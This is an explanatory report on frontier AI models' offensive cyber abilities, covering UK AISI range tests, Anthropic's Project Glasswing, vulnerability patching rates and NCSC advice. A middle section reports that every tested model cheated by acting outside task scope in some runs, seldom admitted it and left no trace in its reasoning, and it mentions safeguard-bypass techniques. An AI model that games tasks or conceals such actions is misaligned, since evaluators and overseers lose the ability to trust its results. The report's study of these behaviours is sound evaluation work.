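In May, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones could partly be luck. The two checkpoints together succeeded in nine of twenty attempts, and if they were equally good, the newer one would lead by at least this much about 18% of the time. But the Cooling Tower result also suggests that the newer checkpoint is better. Anthropic gave that checkpoint to its partners too, so anyone who relied on the April figures would probably have underestimated the model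 those partners were using.

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in the May figures. A rival company had matched the first Mythos checkpoint within weeks, which made it much harder to argue that Mythos Preview was a freak result or that one company's restrictions could contain the problem. A tester that examines several companies' models in the same way can make this comparison, but a developer normally lacks access to its competitors' models with their safeguards off.

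The length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability also rose quickly, according to UK AISI's estimates. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which multiplies it by about 2.8 each year. By February 2026 the estimate was every 4.7 months, which multiplies it by about 5.9 each year. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above even the faster trend, although it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

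### Which of Anthropic's claims the institute could check

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had discovered thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, some of them decades old, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Anthropic also said the model could turn such flaws into fully working exploits, as New Zealand's NCSC noted in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*.

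UK AISI confirmed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own and carry out multi-stage attacks that would take human professionals days. The testers had explicitly told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The institute concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once given network access.

These tests could not confirm Anthropic's claim of thousands of zero-days. The Last Ones contains a route its designers put there, so completing it doesn't show how many unknown flaws a model has found in real software. To check the number, an outsider would need Anthropic's list, or a large sample of it, and enough experts to judge whether each flaw is real and serious.

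The security firm XBOW came closer to testing this claim. According to The Decoder, XBOW's team of ten experts found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. Mythos Preview found flaws in a protective component of Chromium, the open-source browser project, where earlier models had produced only false alarms. This supports the claim that Mythos Preview can find flaws in important real software, but does not show whether there were thousands of them.

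XBOW was less impressed by the model's judgement and value for money. Giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results at lower cost. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to about 50 companies, which some critics dismissed as a publicity move. The outside results make it hard to argue that the danger was invented, but XBOW's comparison suggests that keeping one model from attackers achieves less when a rival model can do similar work.

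### Defenders, computing budgets and cheating

The April tests were easier than a real attack. The Last Ones had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. On a guarded network, defenders might notice a clumsy attack at step five and stop it.

The token limit has the opposite effect. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expected further gains beyond that. An attacker who paid for more tokens might therefore succeed more often than 3 times in 10.

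Then, in July 2026, the institute published a study of cheating, the problem that had kept METR from getting a firm measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI counts any action outside the scope of the task. UK AISI wrote that every model it had tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat. None had instructions to do so. The Decoder gave the following rates:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
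| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The institute found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. It does not use "cheating" to imply that a model intended to deceive. Asking models about cheating afterwards does not reliably expose it, since they said the behaviour was wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Their chains of thought often contained no reasoning about the cheating.

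If these rates hold on the ranges, even at the lowest of them, ten runs would more likely than not include at least one with cheating. Testers therefore can't just count the runs in which the model reached the goal. They also have to check what the model did in each of those runs, and a single run can be tens of millions of tokens long. UK AISI has since released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and find the parts that deserve a closer look.

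Some of the errors are the tester's own. CyberScoop described a case in which UK AISI had misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it, and the model tried to cheat with remarkable persistence.

### A network with no planted way in

UK AISI wrote in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. It then built harder ones, in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute announced the first results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

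The institute built Zero Energy with SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to the technical report as described by Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The network follows many standard defensive practices and has automated security controls. Unlike The Last Ones, which has a known attack path, Zero Energy has no route planted by its designers, so a model that completes it has found one they did not mean to leave.

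UK AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Complete takeovers | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. UK AISI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

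Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate, despite the small sample. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding all twelve times. Mythos Preview's results on the much easier range in April were compatible with a true success rate as low as 7%.

Dividing median cost by median time gives between $10 and $11 an hour for both Astra models, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper overall mainly because it finished sooner. Many headlines used its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but a typical run took nearly three times as long. Some coverage also compared those five hours with the five months people had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and doesn't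 show how a human attacker would have done.

The models' methods surprised UK AISI more than their speed. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute called this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its ranges before. Defenders who prepare only for known techniques would be less protected against an attacker that can work out new ones.

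### The set-up error

UK AISI misconfigured the range, so the models started each test with more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login credentials, but they were effectively in the position of an intruder who already has a foothold. Zero Energy therefore tested whether a model could get from that foothold to control of the network, not whether it could break in from outside.

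Starting inside the network is still useful to test, and human security testers often do it because intruders do get in. The error also doesn't explain the gap between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed despite it. But because of the error, the result doesn't show that an AI model can now break into a well-protected company from the internet. The next version of the range will test starting from the internet and starting inside the network separately.

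In April, UK AISI said its future ranges would include active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy had automated controls but no security team watching and reacting, so UK AISI could not say whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or cause damage on a live network. The range is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but less to search through.

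The lack of internet access throughout the tests may also have held the models back, since they could not look anything up or download tools. Internet access was available in the July exercise, in which agents took action against real people. UK AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling".

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a private test, the model had an average success rate of 100% in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, whereas UK AISI saw the same model take over a hardened network in every finished run.

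Both results can be right, because "hardened" has no single meaning, the targets were different, and UK AISI's models began with a foothold they were not supposed to have. Irregular also measured evasion, the ability to avoid being noticed, which Zero Energy did not test. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, almost no improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. For an organisation with a good monitoring team, this is the most encouraging result in either evaluation.

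### Four days in November

Constantin reports that from 10 to 13 November, UK AISI had access to a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the usual cyber safeguards. OpenAI published the system card on 17 November, and UK AISI published its results two weeks later. The institute therefore finished testing before launch.

Four working days is a fifth of the testing time in the European code. It was enough here because the model kept succeeding, but repeated failures would have been hard to interpret.

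The institute also needed enough computing capacity to run several copies of the test at once. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours would take about 185 hours one after another, and four days have only 96. With a model as slow as GPT-6 Astra, each copy of the range would have had time for about two typical runs. A smaller institute with the same four days and only one copy might have got only a few results, so a standard that guarantees a set number of days of access does not ensure equally good evidence.

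A range test does not require white-box access. The institute did not need it to show that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over the network, though deeper access might have helped the institute explain a failure.

According to Thesis9, OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cyber work and extra vetting for people who want broader access. UK AISI's Zero Energy results do not cover that protected version. OpenAI reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in the company's own tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the model still did not refuse about one request in twelve, before any other layer of protection. In February 2026 UK AISI had published an automated technique for getting past even the best-defended systems, so British officials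 had good reason not to treat refusals as a permanent barrier.

### The NCSC's warning

The NCSC responded to UK AISI's announcement the same day with a post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks. Those most at risk do not meet Cyber Essentials, the NCSC's scheme of basic protections, or its Cyber Assessment Framework. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) describes the advice in detail and notes that the NCSC also cautioned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

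The NCSC's judgement about British networks goes beyond what UK AISI measured, because Zero Energy is one fictional company. To judge real companies, the NCSC had to combine the test results with what it knows about how well British organisations protect themselves. OpenAI is in a much worse position to make that judgement, and UK AISI could not have made it from the range alone.

The warning has three priorities for technical teams:

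- Reduce what the organisation exposes to the internet. Disconnect systems that do not need to be online, put many of the others behind identity checks or a private network, monitor them continuously, and patch them within hours instead of days.
- Take old systems offline if they face the internet and nobody can scan, patch or monitor them. Until then, assume that an attacker may already be inside.
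- Strengthen everything else, with passkeys or multi-factor authentication, tested backups, practice in responding to incidents, and the removal of unsupported software.

The NCSC acknowledges that none of this advice is new. UK AISI had already recommended security updates, access controls, proper configuration and logging in April, after the Mythos Preview test. The deadlines have changed, and the NCSC now thinks a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

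The order of the priorities is a little odd as a response to Zero Energy. The NCSC puts the internet-facing edge first, but the set-up error meant the models started behind it. The range better supports the third priority, because it showed what can happen once an attacker is inside. Patching also closes only flaws that somebody has already found, whereas these models found routes the designers had missed. The advice about the edge may well be right, but other evidence, such as Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws, supports it better.

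The NCSC also expects such attacks to be detectable, but that helps only if somebody reacts in time. A GPT-6.2 Astra run of median length that started at 6 pm would end shortly before 9:30 the next morning. An organisation that checks its alerts only during office hours could lose control of its whole network overnight.

Part of the urgency comes from open-weight models. In July, UK AISI estimated that recent open models matched the cyber ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. That month it also found, with CAISI, that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models. The NCSC uses a lag of four to six months and expects comparable ability in open models during 2027. Counting from GPT-6.2 Astra's launch in November, that lag would end between March and May. OpenAI's filters and vetting would then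 no longer keep this level of ability from attackers, who could remove an open model's safeguards.

### What defenders had not heard from OpenAI

OpenAI had disclosed its overall conclusion about the danger two weeks before UK AISI published. The company's internal rules include a "Critical" threshold for cyber security, the highest tier, which a model can reach in two ways. One is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many real and well-protected critical systems and turn them into working exploits, all with no human involved. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. In August OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level for the coming Astra model, and the November system card rated both GPT-6.2 models as Critical.

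The institute said that its results supported the rating. Zero Energy is relevant to the second route to the threshold, an attack on a hardened target from a general goal, but not to the first, which concerns many real systems. The confirmation has some value because OpenAI defined the "Critical" category, measured it and applied it to its own product. A sceptical security manager could dismiss OpenAI's rating as marketing or legal caution, but would find it harder to dismiss the results of a British government body that does not sell the model and had expected its range to last much longer.

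Defenders also got figures they could use in planning. A takeover typically took less than a day and cost less than $200 in model use, and a model released in July could not do it under the same conditions. A real crime would cost more, since an attacker would also have to get around the safeguards and obtain a foothold. But KBY Technologies is probably right that a price of $168 would not deter a motivated attacker.

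UK AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so there is no comparison with other companies' models yet. It plans to test others. UK AISI spent five months building the range, but the first time it was used, two models succeeded in every completed run. The range may therefore not separate models very well, since those two now differ only in speed and cost.

The test also did not give organisations a list of flaws to fix. When CAISI found the holes in ChatGPT Agent, it could tell OpenAI what was wrong. Zero Energy is a fictional company, so the weaknesses in its network do not show where a real organisation's are. The NCSC could tell a hospital to patch faster, but not which unknown flaw in the hospital's software an attacker would find first. Defenders can look for that flaw themselves with the same kind of model. UK AISI and the NCSC had encouraged this on 30 March,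 before the Mythos Preview results, in a joint post that UK AISI introduced in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. They suggested using AI to find weak points, investigate alerts and isolate suspicious programs. However, defenders who want to use the strongest models first have to get access to them.

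## Early access for defenders: Project Glasswing and similar programmes

Under a restricted release, a developer offers a model only to organisations it has approved. This gives them time to use the model to find flaws in their own software and patch them before attackers have anything comparable. Anthropic, which runs the best documented programme of this kind, never expected the advantage to last. In June 2026 it predicted that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. The value of the head start therefore depends on which organisations get it and how much they can patch before it ends.

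### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview, and gave about 50 partners access to the model. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, lists Amazon, Apple and Nvidia among them. Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), mentions Cisco and Cloudflare. The initial partners build or maintain software that many other organisations depend on, so one repair can protect many people outside the programme.

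In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new group brought in more companies from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Giving priority to organisations with that reach is sensible, but it almost inevitably leaves out a regional hospital or a small country's tax office. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got a place after weeks of asking.

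After one month, the first partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they or Anthropic rated as high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Outsiders can't check most of these figures, because Anthropic has published totals and a few examples but not the partners' findings. It has a decent reason to withhold them. By convention, the software industry keeps a new flaw private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner, so that users can update before attackers learn the details. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that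 something about the data looked wrong, and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it.

### From a finding to a patch

Much more information is public about open-source software, which Anthropic has scanned itself. Anthropic keeps a dashboard of what its models find and what happens next (Anthropic, 2026). Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, which makes a comparison possible.

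| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The two columns are not perfectly comparable, since the May count covered Mythos Preview and the November count covers all of Anthropic's Claude models.

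Anthropic reports possible flaws to maintainers in two ways. It passes some to six outside security firms, which reproduce the problem, judge its severity and write a report. By November these firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 (94%). Only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had gone to maintainers by this route. Some of the rest were duplicates or flaws that a maintainer would be unlikely to fix, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real bugs are waiting because nobody has had time to report them. It sent the other 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

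UK AISI's cyber ranges could not test the claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, but the firms' reviews provide some evidence. By May, outside firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic had assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be high or critical. Another 4,450 findings with the same rating had not yet been assessed, so a total in the thousands is believable. But Anthropic engaged these firms, and its definition of a real flaw includes bugs that somebody else had already reported.

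Maintainers rate flaws as less severe than Claude does. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined the public ledger that accompanies the dashboard. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity classes, while maintainers put 51.3% there. Of the five findings that Daniel Stenberg received for curl, the widely used data-transfer tool he maintains, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a vulnerability.

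Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, questions Anthropic's accuracy because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). This criticism is weaker than it looks, because the number fixed mostly reflects how fast maintainers work. The 247 made up about 9% of the ledger's 2,736 entries, close to the 8.6% error rate Anthropic was reporting at the time. His complaint about the bookkeeping is stronger, since the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws in September, more than twice as many as the ledger.

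The ledger lets outsiders check whether Anthropic rewrote a finding after listing it. For each finding that it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short string computed from the details that would change if anyone altered them. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can confirm that they match the hash. A match doesn't show that the flaw was real, or when the company found it, since the dates come from Anthropic's own records.

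### Why so few patches

Anthropic gave three explanations in May for the low number of patches: many reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people fixing the flaws were overloaded. By November the first explanation was weaker, though many of the reports were still recent. Overload looks like the main reason. Several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. They were already dealing with many poor bug reports written with other AI tools.

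According to Anthropic, a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include patched flaws, and most had not been patched, so patching may be slower than it suggests. Maintainers seem to patch the most dangerous flaws first. In May they had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws in the top two severity classes, about 14%, compared with about 2% of the others.

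Companies fix their own code much faster than open-source maintainers do. Anthropic also sells a scanning tool called Claude Security. In its first three weeks, customers used it with the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 in total by the same date. Anthropic points out that a company scanning its own code doesn't have to persuade volunteers to fix it.

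The dashboard also doesn't count how many users installed the 629 patches, so Anthropic knew of at most 629 flaws that had been fixed on users' machines.

### A public model and its restricted twin

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos. One week later it released one with safeguards. As Poireault (2026), in *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*, reported, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, but when a question touched on certain subjects, including cyber security, an older and weaker model answered instead. Mythos 5 went first to Glasswing partners. (Three days later the American government ordered both offline.)

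Anthropic has kept this arrangement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) again describes one model with two levels of safeguards. Version 5.2, released on 9 November, is also one model with two levels of safeguards.

The safeguards hinder defenders outside the programme, because a filter that stops attackers will also stop some legitimate work. According to Anthropic, the safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average. That average covers all users, most of whom never ask about vulnerabilities, so a security team would presumably trigger them far more often.

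Anthropic started its Cyber Verification Program in the spring to let security professionals do work such as vulnerability research and authorised attack tests without some of the usual safeguards. It widened access in October, according to *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. iTnews' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that it also introduced several tiers.

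TrustList's product listing *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists three ways an organisation can now get the model. It can qualify through the cyber programme or a similar one for life sciences, or, if it is an enterprise customer, use the model through Claude Security. Organisations can't get it for ordinary software work. Verified security teams in the American public sector have had access through Amazon's government cloud since the end of November, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026).

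Price has become less of a barrier. Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens, while Mythos 5.2 costs $40, the same as its public counterpart. A small organisation's main problem is now more likely to be getting approval or finding staff who can act on the results.

OpenAI, which has its own programme for defenders, Daybreak, made a similar split between public and vetted users when it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

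Illumio and Rapid7, which both sell security products, disagreed about whether the split would protect anyone. Andrew Rubin of Illumio told Poireault that limits on what users can ask don't change what the model can do, and that attackers would target the capability itself. Douglas McKee of Rapid7 expected most people to use Fable for everyday work, and wanted Anthropic to keep giving Mythos to vetted defenders. Their points are compatible, because if Rubin is right that the safeguards will eventually fail, defenders benefit from getting the full model sooner.

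### Access for assessment and access for repair

UK AISI gets access to a model to assess it, while a Glasswing partner gets access to repair its own software. These uses need different permissions and produce different information. A partner has no reason to test whether a criminal could get past the safeguards or whether the model misbehaves when it is not being monitored, and its findings about its own code are usually secret. UK AISI can publish its results, but the networks it uses for testing are fictional, so there is nothing in them to repair.

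Sometimes one kind of access does serve the other purpose. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is an example. Earlier in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). Those 14 equalled almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. Mozilla then found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities while testing Mythos Preview.

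Mozilla was trying to make its browser safer, but its searches also produced evidence about the two models that tests with planted flaws could not. The software was real, people had been searching it for years, and Mozilla, as the maintainer, decided which findings counted as flaws. The increase in flaws found does not cleanly measure how much better Mythos Preview is, because Mozilla may have put more effort into the second search. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) also notes that the severity of the 271 flaws was not public.

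UK AISI went in the other direction and used its position as a tester to repair its own systems. UK AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of a copy of the cloud platform its researchers use. The copy contained no real data, but its defences matched those of the live platform, so any weakness in one was likely to exist in the other. The team assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, and tried three methods:

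- A model read the source code and reported possible problems. This was the easiest method to set up and produced the most warnings, but many were exaggerated or wrong. The most experienced engineers had to sort through them, so it ended up taking the most human time.
- A model worked on its own inside the copied platform and tried to reach information it should not have been able to read.
- A security researcher worked with a model, approved each action and followed up the best leads by hand.

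Both methods that involved acting on the platform found the same unexpected weakness, which would have let one user access other users' work and data. Exploiting it took five steps, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of model time. UK AISI fixed the weakness.

The exercise also tested alerting systems. A basic commercial one flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it. The NCSC expects attacks by AI to be detectable, and this small trial suggests that detection depends a lot on which monitoring product an organisation has bought.

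### The British government's trials

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a joint body of the NCSC and a government department, tried the same idea on a larger scale. For a month it held weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to search code the government had already published. Specialists from UK AISI and the NCSC helped. Because the code was public, the teams could send it to an American AI company with little extra review.

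The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that the teams made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. Some of the weaknesses were already known and covered by other protections, but others were new and serious, including one that could have let an outsider run code in the automated system behind an important government service and possibly steal its credentials. The government fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

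Each team built its own method. One used a chain of six AI agents, each checking the previous one's work, and a person then verified every result. Another ran conventional scanners first and gave their output to the models as leads. The centre concluded that the design of this process mattered more than the choice of model, and that with a good design, many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well. If that's right, both organisations and attackers without access to Mythos are missing less than the publicity suggests.

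The programme has since grown and is now called Project Dromos. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026) said two pilots had found a total of 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. The accompanying Cabinet Office announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), links these pilots to the earlier case study, so the 1,352 probably include the 407 findings.

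The total is hard to interpret because, according to *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026), the government has not broken it down by severity or department. Narayan said the pilots had found and "addressed" the vulnerabilities, which may include cases where another protection already covered the weakness, as in the first trial. The government has confirmed fixes for all the critical ones. Even on a cautious reading, these departments repaired serious flaws much faster than open-source maintainers did, probably because the people who ran the model worked for the organisations that owned the code.

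Scanning code covers only part of the risk. In late November, intruders who may have used AI tools attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, and officials took systems offline as a precaution. Nothing published so far shows whether the attack involved code that Dromos had searched.

The government is spending another £24 million to extend the programme, nearly 2,000 times the token bill for the first trial, so running the model is evidently not most of the work. Ministers are also uneasy about relying on foreign companies for it. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) quotes one who said that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas".

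### The case for restriction, and who is left out

Anthropic argues that the danger comes from the delay between finding software flaws and fixing them. Models have made finding flaws quick and cheap, but people still write, test and install the patches, which is slow. If a model like Mythos became public without strong safeguards while this delay lasts, almost anyone could exploit flaws that developers had not yet fixed. Giving the model first to the defenders of the most widely used software reduces this danger. In the long run, Anthropic expects defenders to have the advantage, because developers will catch flaws before they release their software.

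The company also accepts that its programme is far too small. In June, when it had admitted about 200 participants, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools.

CEPS's main objection is that a head start for defenders is a good idea only if it reaches more than the companies that were already large enough to be included. A European bank or water company that wanted early access had to ask a private American company, and the American government could then take that access away. The expansion to more than 15 countries partly answers this objection. Shared software also helps, because when Mozilla fixes Firefox, a bank in Warsaw gets the fix in the next update without having applied for anything. The same goes for wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview found a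 flaw in it that would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website, and the maintainers have since patched it.

But shared software is only part of what the bank runs. Nobody in Glasswing will search the payment system that the bank's own programmers wrote, or notice that the bank has set up its cloud accounts badly. UK AISI's five-step weakness was likewise specific to one organisation. The bank can use a public model, which will find many ordinary flaws but may refuse or hand over to a weaker model when the work starts to resemble an attack.

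Small open-source projects need people to deal with reported flaws more than they need new reports, so giving an overloaded volunteer access to Mythos could make the backlog longer. Anthropic has a partnership with the Open Source Security Foundation to help maintainers sort through reports, and many of its Glasswing partners use the model to write patches as well as to find flaws. Paid help with repairs would probably do these projects more good than access to the model. The objection is therefore strongest for organisations such as foreign banks and utilities, which have their own code and competent engineers but have not been approved for access.

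### How long the head start lasts

The length of defenders' head start depends on how soon attackers can get a comparable model without safeguards. That model would most likely be open-weight. UK AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases the two ends of that range on different tests. On 70 narrow hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network called The Last Ones, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI trusts the second result less because it has only a few such networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to draw out their full ability,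 so the true lag could be a little shorter.

Open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with the closed models and $46 with GLM-5.2. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, though that model didn't get as far.

At the usual lag of four to seven months, open models would have matched Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, between early August and early November. Even a seven-month lag would have ended within days of Anthropic's November update, when 88% of the reported open-source flaws had no known patch. UK AISI warned that its measurements don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made, so defenders' head start may have lasted longer this time.

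Some of those flaws had only just been reported, so that percentage makes the maintainers look slower than they are. A simplified example separates the speed of repair from the arrival of new reports. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that maintainers learn of 1,000 flaws on the first day, and that each month they patch a fixed share, r, of those still open. After m months the number left is

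1,000 × (1 − r)^m

| Share patched each month | Unpatched after 4 months | Unpatched after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 885 | 808 |
| 10% | 656 | 478 |
| 25% | 316 | 133 |
| 50% | 63 | 8 |

The top row is a rough figure for open-source software, based on Anthropic's dashboard. Between May and November, the number of known patches rose by 532, while the number of reported flaws still open averaged about 3,000. The new patches therefore equal about 18% of the open flaws over a little more than five months, or just over 3% a month. The estimate is crude because the two counts cover different models and some patches go unannounced. Serious flaws also get fixed faster than the rest.

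If maintainers fix 3% of the open flaws each month, extending the head start from four months to seven, the short and long estimates of the lag, gets only 77 more flaws patched. Raising the repair rate from 3% to 10% gets 229 more patched, even if the head start lasts only four months. To patch 90% of the flaws, maintainers would have to fix about 44% of the open ones each month over four months, or 28% over seven. Both rates are far above anything the open-source figures suggest, but organisations that scan and repair their own code may be able to reach them.

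The example is too optimistic in assuming that every organisation starts on the first day. The 150 that joined Glasswing in June started eight weeks late. If the lag was four months, they had about nine weeks left, and after that time an organisation that patches 25% of its open flaws each month would still have more than half of them unpatched. A foreign bank that never got approval had no head start, and by the time the open model was released it would have fixed only the flaws it could find and fix using public tools.

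## The European Union's wait to test Mythos

In spring 2026 the European Union's institutions were in much the same position as that foreign bank. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, but the European Commission could not confirm until September that the Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing a Mythos model. ENISA supports European governments and institutions on cyber security but does not regulate AI companies. Legal power over Anthropic lies with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

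### From announcement to access

In April, POLITICO asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that only Germany's agency, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. Those talks had given the BSI some insight into how the model worked, but no chance to test it. ENISA would not say whether it was in contact with the company. The AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic through the voluntary code of practice, but did not answer when POLITICO asked whether they had discussed Mythos. By then, UK AISI had tested the model and published its results.

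In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. They warned that the EU's cyber security rules were not ready for the new AI hacking tools and called for ENISA to get access. The Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, but the company declined, citing short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the committee that talks with Anthropic had not produced access, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Within days, OpenAI offered the Commission a cyber-capable model of its own.

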